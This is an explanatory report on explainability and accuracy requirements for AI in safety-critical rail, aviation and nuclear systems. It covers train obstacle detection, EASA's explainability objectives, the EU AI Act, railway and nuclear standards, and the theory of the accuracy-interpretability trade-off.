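# Explainability and accuracy of AI in safety-critical rail, aviation and nuclear systems

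## What it means to explain an AI system that controls a train, an aircraft or a reactor

The brakes of a train, the flight controls of an airliner and the emergency shutdown system of a reactor are safety-critical systems because their failure can cause death, serious injury or severe environmental damage. Programmers have traditionally written the software for such systems by hand. Manufacturers now want to add artificial intelligence (AI) to it, chiefly for tasks that hand-written programs handle poorly, such as recognising objects in camera images. Regulators and engineers increasingly ask that this AI be explainable, so that people can find out why it produced its results.

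A driverless regional train with a forward-facing camera has to determine whether the track ahead is clear. Driverless metros have existed for decades, but Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* that these metros run in closed environments, with secured tracks and platform screen doors, where engineers can neglect unexpected obstacles. A regional train runs in the open, where people, animals and cars can get onto its track.

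In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) describe one component of such a train, a track detector from the safe.trAIn research project. It takes a camera image and labels each pixel 1 if it belongs to the track and 0 if it does not. According to the survey *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), on-board systems usually find the track first and then search for obstacles only within that region. Further software classifies whatever lies there, and the result can trigger the brakes. *Beyond object identification* (2024), a study of how train drivers judge the risk of collision, stresses that besides classifying an object correctly, the system must also determine whether it poses a risk and calls for a response.

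The track detector is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers collect images, people mark the track in each one, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the network's output matches these markings, called labels. The developers then fix the parameters and install the network on the train, where it has limited computing power and little time for each image. This is an example of embedded AI, a trained model that runs inside a machine or its control equipment.

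An obstacle detection system can make two kinds of error. It can report a clear track when an obstacle is present, and the train may then hit the obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues take this as the main hazard in their analysis. The system can also report an obstacle when the track is clear, which makes the train stop unnecessarily. Unnecessary stops reduce availability, the share of time or cases in which a system performs its function instead of stopping or handing over to a person.

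### How engineers justify conventional software

Before the train may carry passengers, its builder has to convince an assessor that it is safe enough. The evidence and argument for this are called assurance, and the document that sets them out is called a safety case. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual process as a V. Engineers work down from requirements through design to code, then back up through verification and testing until they have checked the finished system against its purpose.

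Traceability connects the stages of the V. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), a team from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, explain that the current aviation software standard requires links between requirements and code in both directions. Suppose a requirement states that the train shall brake when it exceeds the permitted speed by 5 km/h. An assessor can trace this requirement to the code that implements it, which shows that nobody forgot the function. The assessor can also trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves. A line that serves none may make the software do something nobody asked for. Vidot and colleagues conclude that conventional software needs no separate explainability, because requirements and traceability already account for every line.

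A trained network breaks this chain. Its parameters are numbers in a long sequence of multiplications and additions, and no single number implements a requirement. An assessor who asks why a parameter has its value can learn only that training put it there. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) says that the behaviour of a learned program comes from data rather than from the instructions that determine a conventional program's behaviour. This white paper came from a working group that included Airbus, the French railway operator SNCF and the electronics company Thales.

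The difficulty begins with the requirement, before any code is written. In Vidot and colleagues' example of runway detection, no text can describe every way a runway may look to a camera in every light and weather, with the biases of every sensor. Developers therefore gather images, possibly millions, and "bet" that the data will complete the requirement. The National Academies conclude that the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. That specification always has gaps, because nobody can collect every possible combination of camera image and laser scanner reading. Safety then depends on the assumption that when an input lies between two training examples, the network's output will lie between the two correct answers. This is hard to ensure for some learning algorithms.

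Training data are also hard to review. Schnitzer and colleagues note that one person labelling images for the track detector may mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track structure. A reviewer could spot that ambiguity in a sentence of a written requirement, but in a training set it is spread across thousands of images. Accidental patterns are even harder to see, because a network can learn the wrong cue even when every label is right. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that treated background snow as evidence of a bear.

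One way to limit the damage is to restrict the system to an operational design domain, the stated set of conditions under which it is meant to operate. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train manufacturer Alstom, gives a simple example of a factory model that inspects photographs of welds. Experts fixed an acceptable image brightness, a rotation of at most 30 degrees either way and a shift of the workpiece of at most 5 millimetres. The conditions on an open railway are much harder to specify. For the track detector, Schnitzer and colleagues derive a list that includes sensor noise, bad light, dust or droplets on the lens, bad weather and partly hidden objects, but they concede that it is difficult to show any such list is complete. The train must also detect when it has left its domain. The National Academies warn that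 if this detection also relies on machine learning, it too will make errors.

### What counts as an explanation

If nobody can trace a network's behaviour to requirements, an explanation of how it reaches its results might partly make up for that, which is the main engineering reason for asking for explainability. The standard definition, quoted by Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, comes from ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international technical standard. It says that an AI system has explainability if it can convey the "important factors" behind its results in a form that people can understand. It does not require a complete account of the computation.

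The March 2025 draft of a later specification, ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), describes explainability as enabling "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour. Under the draft, an explanation may express either a rationale, which identifies what actually affected the decision, or a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision whether or not the system used it. The difference is important for safety. Suppose a train brakes and the screen shows a person on the track. The person justifies braking, but the network may have reacted to a shadow, in which case it might not brake for a person without one. How well an explanation matches what the model actually computed is called its faithfulness, and even a very unfaithful explanation can satisfy its audience.

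The most direct way to get a faithful explanation is to use a transparent model, which a person can follow from input to output without an added explanation. Examples include a short rule list, a small decision tree or a physical equation. An opaque model, usually a large neural network, is one whose workings a person cannot follow directly, even with access to the model file. ISO/IEC's draft treats a model as interpretable only if its structure or content is intelligible, and says that millions of parameters usually are not. A decision tree with 100,000 branches would be opaque to its users for the same reason.

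The alternative for opaque models is a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after training. Grad-CAM, a common method for images, colours the pixels that contributed most to a classification. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues show an example in which a network classified a picture as a train and the colour is concentrated on the bogie, the wheeled frame under the carriage. SHAP, a common method for tabular data, uses a formula from game theory to divide the model's output among the inputs according to how much each contributed.

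Transparent models and post-hoc methods can both provide global explanations, which describe how a model behaves in general, and local explanations, which give the reasons for a single output. In a small decision tree, the whole tree is the global explanation, and the path that one case takes through it is the local one. Post-hoc methods mostly start by explaining single outputs, but engineers can combine these explanations to see how the model behaves in general. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the example of a model that predicted from nine features whether passengers would choose an express or a local train. Plotting the SHAP values of all the passengers together showed that the longer the trip, the more likely the model was to predict the express.

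The same paper cautions against relying on such pictures because features like these probably correlate with one another, which makes SHAP likely to misrepresent how the model reached its output. It argues that only a model that is interpretable by design can currently guarantee a trustworthy explanation. The manufacturer does use post-hoc methods on models in production, but for debugging and insight, where a misleading picture would do much less harm than in a braking system.

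### Who needs an explanation

The meaning of "explainable" depends on who will use the explanation. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) sorts the needs for explanation by who is asking, for what purpose and when. For a train, four people matter most.

The developer wants to find faults before the train runs. If a heat map showed that the track detector responded to a trackside fence, the developer would collect images of track without fences and retrain the detector. The National Academies consider this use important because ordinary accuracy tests can miss a shortcut that is present in both the training and test images. They also mention altering the background of an image to see whether the output changes, a check that doesn't require explaining the model.

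An assessor has to decide whether to approve the system before it enters service, and so mainly needs a global explanation. In a medical example, McDermid and colleagues trained two neural networks to predict when intensive-care patients could come off a ventilator. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%, but a post-hoc method indicated that the slightly more accurate one gave more weight to age and gender, while the other relied more on the signs a clinician would consider. An assessor with only the accuracy figures would have had no reason to ask about this difference. But the example assumes that the post-hoc method described the networks correctly, and Delseny and colleagues observed in the same year that concrete methods for producing evidence of that were still lacking.

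An operator has limited time to take in an explanation. Delseny and colleagues argue that when an automated system hands over control, the operator needs to understand the situation, the reason for the handover, the problem the system could not solve and the actions now available. Details of the model's internal logic could be harmful because they could slow the operator's reaction. An operator who instead supervises a moving vehicle and may overrule it needs a quick indication of which element of the surroundings led to the system's decision, perhaps as an outline drawn over the camera view. McDermid and colleagues doubt that explanations given in the moment would be of much practical use to drivers of automated cars.

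The accident investigator, by contrast, can take months to establish why the system failed on one occasion and how far the fault extends. The detector might have missed a pedestrian because of one freak reflection, or it might miss everyone in dark clothing at dusk, in which case every train with the same software has to stop running. Delseny and colleagues single out the extent of the fault as difficult to establish, because training determines it and no design document records it.

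An explanation that serves one of these people may therefore be useless to another. A requirement that a system "be explainable" leaves most of the engineering question unanswered, and regulators in the three industries have answered it differently.

### How rarely a safety function may fail

Assessors will also want more evidence when the stakes are higher. Railways, and many other industries that follow the general standard IEC 61508, grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Each level has a tolerable hazard rate, which is how often the function may fail dangerously. The rates below come from Lefebvre Renard and colleagues and are per hour and per function. The last column converts them into years of continuous operation.

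| Level | Tolerable hazard rate per hour | One dangerous failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

On the Copenhagen Metro, speed control and the interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, are SIL 4, and door control is SIL 3. For obstacle detection on freight trains, Gleirscher and colleagues adopt a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the least strict limit within SIL 3, arguing that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than one involving a passenger train. At that rate, a single train in continuous operation would have one dangerous miss about every 1,140 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would have one roughly every 14 months.

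Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare these rates with the 80 to 99% accuracy typically sought from AI models, and say that railways do not currently use AI to detect obstacles because of the demand for high integrity levels. The two figures measure different things, since accuracy is a share of cases and a hazard rate is a frequency over time. One wrong image among many also need not cause a collision. The gap is still enormous, and proving by testing that a failure is this rare is also difficult.

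McDermid and colleagues hold that explainability trades off against performance, because models simple enough to interpret are less powerful than many others and might perform worse. Some researchers argue that critical decisions should rest only on interpretable models. On a train, a loss of accuracy would mean more missed obstacles or more needless stops, so the size of any loss matters for safety too.

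Designers often compromise by building a small part of the system with transparent methods and using AI for the rest. This can mean two quite different designs. In a hybrid predictor, a transparent model handles some cases and an opaque model handles the others. For example, a short rule might make the train brake whenever radar and a laser scanner both detect a large object between the rails, while the neural network's output is final in every other situation.

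A safety checker is a simple, conventionally built component that accepts or rejects each output the AI proposes before the train acts on it, and never proposes an output itself. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) describes such a checker for trains in shunting yards. It checks the signs that an AI vision system reports, but other measures are needed to guard against signs that the system fails to recognise.

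## What the rules in aviation, rail and nuclear power ask for

As of late 2026, no rule in force in Europe or North America specifically requires the AI in an aircraft, a train or a reactor to be explainable. Europe's aviation regulator has proposed such a requirement, and the European Union's AI Act contains transparency duties that do not apply yet. Railways and nuclear plants still mostly follow standards and safety-case rules that predate modern machine learning.

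These documents differ in legal force. An EU regulation is law, but a technical standard binds a manufacturer only if a law, regulator or customer requires it. Aviation regulators also publish acceptable means of compliance, which are methods they have agreed to accept, though an applicant may propose another. A concept paper or roadmap is not binding, but manufacturers read it to learn what the regulator is likely to ask for.

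### EASA's explainability objectives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, gives the most detailed account of what an explainable system must do in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is advisory, and EASA describes it as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance. However, EASA may refer to it in an individual certification project.

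EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. The ISO definition has no timing requirement, although timing often matters most in a cockpit. EASA distinguishes two types of explainability. Developers, certification authorities and accident investigators need development and post-operational explainability, which is detailed insight into the model. Pilots and air traffic controllers need operational explainability, which is information they can use while working.

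For the first group of objectives, the applicant (the company seeking approval) starts by listing everyone other than the end user who needs an explanation (EXP-01) and describing what each of them needs it for (EXP-02). These needs should include at least strengthening the link between inputs and outputs, detecting remaining bias and showing that the model has no unintended behaviour. The applicant then documents the methods that will meet those needs (EXP-03).

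For a camera system that finds the runway, EASA mentions methods such as visualising what the network's internal filters respond to and producing saliency maps, which are heat maps like those Grad-CAM makes. EASA calls its list illustrative and expects research to change it. EXP-03 sets no minimum level of faithfulness, although EASA's definition requires explanations to be reliable.

The next objectives concern monitoring. The system must indicate its confidence in each output (EXP-04). It must check that its inputs lie within the operational design domain (EXP-05), that its outputs stay within the specified performance limits (EXP-06) and that its confidence remains high enough (EXP-07). It must also record the results of these checks (EXP-08). If fog took the runway detector outside its domain, the pilots would learn that they should not rely on it, but not how it recognises a runway.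 EASA's explainability objectives therefore include several functions that an engineer could build without explaining the model.

The Concept Paper lists three purposes for recording. Recordings help the airline monitor whether it is using the system safely, the manufacturer look for drift between the conditions it assumed and those the aircraft meets, and investigators reconstruct accidents. Only accident investigation might require a crash-protected recorder.

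### What a pilot or controller is owed

EASA proposes judging explanations for end users by five attributes: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. The applicant first decides which outputs need an explanation (EXP-10). Explanations must be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11) and let the user assess whether the system's decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12). If an assistant recommends diverting to another airport, for example, EASA suggests that a relevant explanation could include the goal of the recommendation, the weight given to each factor, the circumstances the system considered and the source of its weather data. Weather sources matter in ordinary flying too, since two pilots using different ones can disagree without knowing why.

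A pilot cannot read all of that during an emergency. Under EXP-13, the applicant should therefore match the amount of detail to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust in the system. Explanations should be short when time is critical. Where the system allows it, users should be able to adjust the detail (EXP-14), for instance before the flight.

The allowance for trust is questionable. EASA reasons that a user who trusts the system may accept less detail, while one who does not may want more. But the purpose of EXP-12 is to let the user catch an inappropriate decision, and a pilot who trusts the system too much is the most likely to miss it. EASA recognises elsewhere in the paper that an explanation should sometimes lower the user's trust, as when it reveals a malfunction.

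How much explanation a user needs depends on how the human and the machine share authority. At Level 1, the human makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2, the system may decide and act, but the human oversees it fully and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a human either monitors it remotely or is not involved.

| EASA level | Example | What the end user needs explained |
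|---|---|---|
| 1A | A display that highlights nearby aircraft | Nothing beyond existing cockpit design rules |
| 1B | An assistant that suggests a diversion airport | Enough to decide whether to accept the suggestion |
| 2A | An assistant that configures the aircraft for landing | What the system decided or did, so that the pilot can work with it |
| 2B | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Enough to negotiate with it towards a common goal |
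| 3A | A drone fleet overseen by one person on the ground | Enough to override it when needed |
| 3B | A fully autonomous flight | Nothing, because there is no end user |

The need for operational explanation grows with the machine's authority, but disappears once no human is involved in the operation. A fully autonomous aircraft would therefore not need to provide explanations in flight. The development objectives would still apply, since EASA expects them to be necessary at every level of authority and to vary mainly with how serious a failure would be.

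### Explanation does not open the most critical functions

In aviation, an item's development assurance level (DAL) determines how rigorously it must be developed. Level A is for items whose failure could be catastrophic, B for the next most serious failures, and so on down. In the Concept Paper, EASA says it will initially accept AI only in items at level C or lower. For unsupervised learning, in which the model finds patterns in unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. EASA set these limits because some methods for showing compliance at the highest levels do not exist yet.

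This limit restricts the use of AI more than any of the explainability objectives do, because even an excellent explanation of a neural network would not persuade EASA to allow it in the most critical flight controls. For now, EASA also rules out lowering the assurance level of any item inside the AI component. In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes justify a lower level for one item by adding a second, independent item that does the same job.

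EASA reports that the high safety standard also pushes some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, which draws conclusions from facts and rules written by people. Such systems are easier to trace. Issue 2 does not cover them, but Proposed Issue 3, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, adds them along with Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

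### The proposed specifications

EASA began turning this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications apply to aviation in general rather than to particular kinds of equipment.

*How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article-by-article summary on the drone-regulation website 120magl, reports that the draft covers Levels 1 and 2 and excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. The draft includes operational explainability in article DS.AI.170, on human-centred design, along with shared situational awareness and error handling. An air traffic control assistant that proposes how to separate two aircraft would have to explain its reasoning clearly, and the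 controller would have to be able to override it instantly.

According to 120magl, the draft also excludes "hybrid AI" with a high safety impact. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a 2025 slide presentation by EASA's Waller, defines hybrid AI as a mixture of machine learning with logic- and knowledge-based methods. A hybrid predictor that pairs written rules with a neural network may therefore fall outside the specifications for now. A safety checker is less likely to be excluded, because the Concept Paper leaves ordinary software items to the existing rules.

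EASA also rules out systems that keep learning in flight. It told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that learning must happen offline and reach the aircraft through controlled, documented updates. An explanation of a model is of little use to an assessor if the model changes soon afterwards.

EASA plans to adopt the general specifications in 2027, according to its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026). They will have little binding effect until a second proposal connects them to the existing rules for each domain, such as airworthiness and air traffic management. The plan scheduled the consultation on that proposal for 2026, but on 10 September 2026 Ryan (2026) still described the second proposal as future work in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses.

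Much of what compliance means in practice will also depend on ED-324, an industry standard that the European standards body EUROCAE is developing. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives the standard's target date as December 2026. The paper quotes earlier research for EASA that describes the link between requirements and implementation in machine learning as "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper then goes too far by suggesting that a neural network lacks the repeatable behaviour of ordinary software. A network with fixed parameters will normally give the same output for the same input.

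### The American approach

The 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is also advisory, but much less specific. Explainability is not among its seven guiding principles, which include working within the existing aviation system, starting with lower-risk uses, relying on industry standards, and distinguishing "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which changes during use.

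The FAA also warns against personifying AI and wants engineers to treat it as a tool for which people are responsible. EASA, by contrast, writes of "human-AI teaming" and of systems that negotiate with pilots. The difference affects what an explanation is for, because a pilot needs to know a teammate's reasons in order to work with it, whereas with equipment the pilot needs to know what it will do and when it has failed.

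Binding American rules already cover part of that second need. Section 25.1302 of the airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes requires equipment that the crew use to behave predictably and unambiguously where it matters to their work, and to allow the crew to intervene. EASA has a matching provision, and the Concept Paper relies on it for Level 1A systems. A manufacturer can comply without revealing anything about the software's inner workings. Section 25.1309 applies whatever technology the manufacturer chooses, and requires catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which aviation authorities usually interpret as less than one in a billion flight hours.

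The FAA could therefore, in principle, approve an unexplained model if other evidence showed that it was safe enough. But that evidence is hard to produce, so the American approach is not obviously more permissive for critical functions.

### How the EU AI Act reaches each sector

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, comes closest to a binding explainability rule. Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to operate transparently enough for deployers, the organisations using them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems, which includes interpreting the output correctly, guarding against over-reliance, and overriding or stopping the system.

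The Act doesn't require a transparent model or a particular explanation for each output. A provider could argue that clear instructions, stated limits and a good display satisfy Article 13. Article 86 separately gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation, but it expressly excludes AI in critical infrastructure, so it doesn't entitle train passengers or people living near a reactor to one.

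Even Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to aircraft and trains. Annex I of the Act divides regulated products into two lists. Makers of products on the first list, such as lifts and toys, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements. The second list covers railways and parts of aviation, and Article 2(2) exempts products on it from almost all of the Act. The Act instead amends the laws for those sectors.

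Article 108 amends the aviation rules so that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts further rules on airworthiness, air traffic management or drones that concern AI safety components. Article 106 adds a similar instruction to the EU directive on railway interoperability. Both articles are addressed to rule-makers, so a manufacturer of a flight computer or a train brake has no new duty until the sector's own rules change. The phrase "into account" also leaves rule-makers room to adapt the requirements, and EASA is attempting to do so for aviation in its proposed specifications.

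The interoperability directive does not cover metros and trams, and Annex III, the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, includes road traffic but not rail. An AI obstacle detector on a metro therefore seems to fall outside both, though one on a regional train could be covered through the directive.

Nuclear power has no equivalent of Article 106 or 108, but the Act could still apply through Annex III, which covers AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. If an AI system that protects a reactor counts as such a component, its provider would have to meet Articles 13 and 14. Nuclear power would then be the only one of the three industries in which the Act's transparency duties apply to the provider without further legislation. The provider could assess its own compliance with the Act but would still have to satisfy the national nuclear regulator separately.

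It is less clear which systems count as safety components. A recital in the Act, which guides interpretation but does not itself create duties, describes them as systems that directly protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. A fire alarm controller clearly fits this description, but an AI that regulates the flow of water to a steam generator might not, because the plant could not run without it, even though its mistakes could be serious.

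In 2026, the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk rules. This law resulted from amendments that the European Commission (2025) proposed as part of a programme to reduce regulatory burdens. According to IntuitionLabs, a software company, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The December 2027 date applies to electricity supply. Neither new date brings detailed duties for aircraft and trains unless the sector rules are ready.

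The omnibus also extended the indirect approach to machinery. In the opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that the omnibus took machinery out of the directly applicable rules and gave the Commission until August 2028 to put AI safeguards into machinery law. Their example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake, leaving no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They also warn that a narrower definition of "safety component" could put AI-supported braking outside the high-risk category. Trains face the same risk because Article 106 also relies on that term.

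### Railway standards

Rail has no counterpart to EASA's objectives. On mainline railways in the EU, a significant technical change must go through the common safety method for risk assessment, which is a binding regulation. The proposer can show that a risk is acceptable by applying a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. An independent body then checks the assessment.

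None of the three requires explainability. The first two, however, will be hard to apply to a driverless train that uses a neural network to watch the track, because established codes barely cover trained networks and hardly any comparable systems are in service. That leaves explicit estimation. For a technical failure that could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the regulation's design target is at most one failure per billion operating hours. Where a failure would typically affect only a few people, the target is at most one per ten million hours, the same limit that Gleirscher and colleagues adopted for their freight train.

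The standards give the detail on how to develop the software. Two of them advise against one use of AI, though people often cite them as banning AI. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has a table of software techniques that lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. EN 50128, the long-standing European standard for railway software, contains a similar entry. The entry concerns software that uses AI to respond flexibly to faults while running, and was not written with networks that look for people on the track in mind. Under IEC 61508, a developer may still use a technique that is "not recommended" after justifying it to the assessor.

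The rest of the standard is a larger obstacle. EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, still requires software to be traceable to its requirements, and a trained network breaks that traceability. Explaining the network would not restore it, because a heat map can show which pixels mattered but not which requirement a parameter implements.

The advisory ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), puts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can apply existing safety standards to Class I technology. They cannot fully apply them to Class II, but they can identify the properties it needs and methods for achieving them. They cannot yet do this for Class III. A small decision tree might belong in Class I, while a neural network's class would depend largely on the task and the available methods.

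TR 5469 lists transparency and explainability among the properties that affect risk, along with the degree of automation, changes in the environment, resistance to malicious inputs and the maturity of the technology. The report also discusses architectures in which a conventional function supervises the AI and keeps the system within safe limits. Under this scheme, a developer could compensate for a model's opacity with evidence about its other properties or with safeguards around it. A technical report cannot impose requirements, so ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to contain them. Until an assessor or a railway authority adopts such a text, the developer and the assessor have to work out compliance for each project.

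### Nuclear regulators

Nuclear regulators have been more cautious about writing AI rules. In September 2024, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper sets out shared principles but creates no new requirements.

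The three regulators propose to treat an AI system according to the consequences of its failure and how much autonomy it has. A program that helps staff search maintenance records would need little scrutiny, while one that acted on a reactor without a person's approval would need a great deal. The paper starts from existing nuclear safety practice and discusses human factors, the architecture around the AI, management over its lifetime and the documentation of its safety. It has no equivalent of EASA's numbered list of what an explanation must contain.

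The NRC's 2023 AI strategic plan uses a similar scale, from systems that offer insight to a human decision-maker up to fully autonomous ones. The plan is also advisory. The binding American requirements cover matters such as quality assurance and the independence of safety systems, and an applicant who wanted to use AI in reactor protection would have to meet them as they stand.

In Britain the operator of a nuclear site must produce a safety case, which ONR's inspectors judge using published Safety Assessment Principles. These principles advise designers to avoid complexity in safety systems, which weighs against a large neural network. When a safety system depends on software, inspectors look for evidence that the developer followed good standards throughout (production excellence) and that people outside the development team examined and tested the finished product (independent confidence-building).

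Developers lack settled standards for training a neural network, and independent analysts cannot review its parameters line by line as they would ordinary code. Statistical testing is still possible. If the operator claims that a protection system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, about 30,000 independent and realistic test demands with no failures would support that claim with 95% confidence. Running that many tests could be practical, at least if a simulator can generate them and the engineers know how often each kind of demand will occur.

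An explanation could help with that last condition. If it showed that the network relied on one sensor's reading far more than expected, testers would know to include faults in that sensor in their tests. The safety case would still depend on the tests and on any conventional protection backing up the AI.

### Is explanation a requirement or a kind of evidence?

The texts differ on whether a safe system must be explainable or whether explainability is one way to show that it is safe. EASA's Concept Paper contains both views. It calls explainability a key property that "any safety-related AI-based system should possess", but it also includes safety risk mitigation as one of its four building blocks because engineers may not always be able to open the "AI black box". EASA then allows them to address the remaining risk in other ways.

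The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. It told Halldale that black-box systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. *Explainable AI* (2026) makes a more technical case for requiring explanation. It argues that certifying a system on performance alone leaves the assessor unsure where the results stop being valid, how the model fails, what biases it has and who is liable. Certifying it on both performance and explanation would let engineers find some of those faults before an accident.

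That argument is strongest for failure rates too low to verify by testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once per billion hours would take about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft. No manufacturer can run such a test, so it needs another kind of evidence. But a post-hoc explanation does not establish the failure rate either, and EASA's objectives give no method for converting a good explanation into a lower estimated rate. EASA also considers explainability "impractical" unless the assurance of the model's training provides confidence in its performance.

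EASA has recently leaned towards proportionality, saying in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context (EASA, 2026). The paper also suggests that organisations may not need to qualify an AI tool (formally show that it is reliable) if they fully and independently verify its outputs. For example, an engineer who uses AI to draft a calculation and then checks all of it would not need an explanation of how the AI reached the answer.

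Much of the disagreement comes from using "explainability" for two different needs. A controller who has seconds to accept or reject an AI's proposal needs a reason for the choice, which a certificate issued years earlier cannot provide. The equipment therefore has to explain its proposals, unless the designer removes the decision from the controller. An assessor needs to know whether the system is safe enough, and should accept tests, independent checks or a simpler model if they establish that better than an explanation does.

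## What theory says about the cost of transparency

An engineer who requires a transparent model has fewer models to choose from. The best transparent model cannot be more accurate than the best model overall, because the full set of models includes the transparent ones. Requiring transparency therefore reduces the best achievable accuracy unless at least one transparent model is about as accurate as the best model of any kind.

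Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, put this in symbols. Let H be the set of all models under consideration, H_I the subset that people judge interpretable, and R(h) the probability that model h gives a wrong answer on a new case. Then

min R(h) over H ≤ min R(h) over H_I

because every model in H_I also belongs to H. If the best decision tree of any size errs on 2% of cases, the best tree with at most ten branches errs on at least 2%. This holds for any definition of "interpretable". Developers could define H_I by a limit on tree size, or by asking people whether a network's heat maps look sensible, as long as the training data do not influence the judgement.

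The inequality allows the best interpretable model to be as accurate as the best model overall. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), the trade-off arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable, so that choosing an interpretable one means losing some accuracy. The dispute is about how often this happens.

### Why a smaller class can produce a better model

Developers can't be certain of choosing the best model in a class, because they have a limited number of examples and pick the model that does best on those. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore split a model's error into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, and estimation error is how much worse the chosen model is than the best one. Delseny and colleagues separate out optimisation error, which arises when the training algorithm stops short of the best fit to the examples.

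Restricting the class can raise approximation error but never lower it. It often lowers estimation error, because a large class contains more models that fit the examples by luck. Ignoring constants, the usual bound on estimation error is √(C/m), where C is the capacity of the class (roughly, how many different patterns its models can fit) and m is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.32 for a class of capacity 1,000 and 0.03 for one of capacity 10. With 10 million examples, the bounds are 0.01 and 0.001, so the smaller class has almost no advantage. A nuclear operator with a few dozen recorded faults might therefore get a more accurate model by insisting on a simple one, while a railway with millions of track images should expect little such benefit.

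An exception arises when the wide class contains a model with almost no errors. The bound for that class can then shrink like C/m, which is much faster. For example, with 100,000 examples, the bound is 0.01 for a wide class of capacity 1,000 that contains a near-perfect model, and 0.03 for a narrow class of capacity 100 that does not. Restricting the choice to the narrow class then raises approximation error and may not reduce estimation error. Safety engineers mostly want models that make almost no errors, so this exception could apply to many of their tasks.

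Requiring transparency can also increase computing time. Suppose an alarm should sound if any one of three conditions holds, and each condition is a short list of sensors that must be on or off. A person could easily read this rule. Dziugaite and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient algorithm can reliably learn rules of this form from examples, unless two classes of computational problem that most experts believe to be different are the same. Efficient learning becomes possible if the algorithm may instead output a long list of three-part checks that must all pass. With 20 sensors, there are up to 64,000 possible checks. The long list can give exactly the same answers as the short rule, but it would be too long for a person to understand.

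*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) extends this kind of analysis to hybrid predictors, which send only some cases to the restricted class.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The evidence comes mainly from structured data, meaning tables with clearly interpretable columns such as temperature or age. Rudin argues that short rule lists and other simple models often do about as well as deep networks on such data if the columns are properly prepared.

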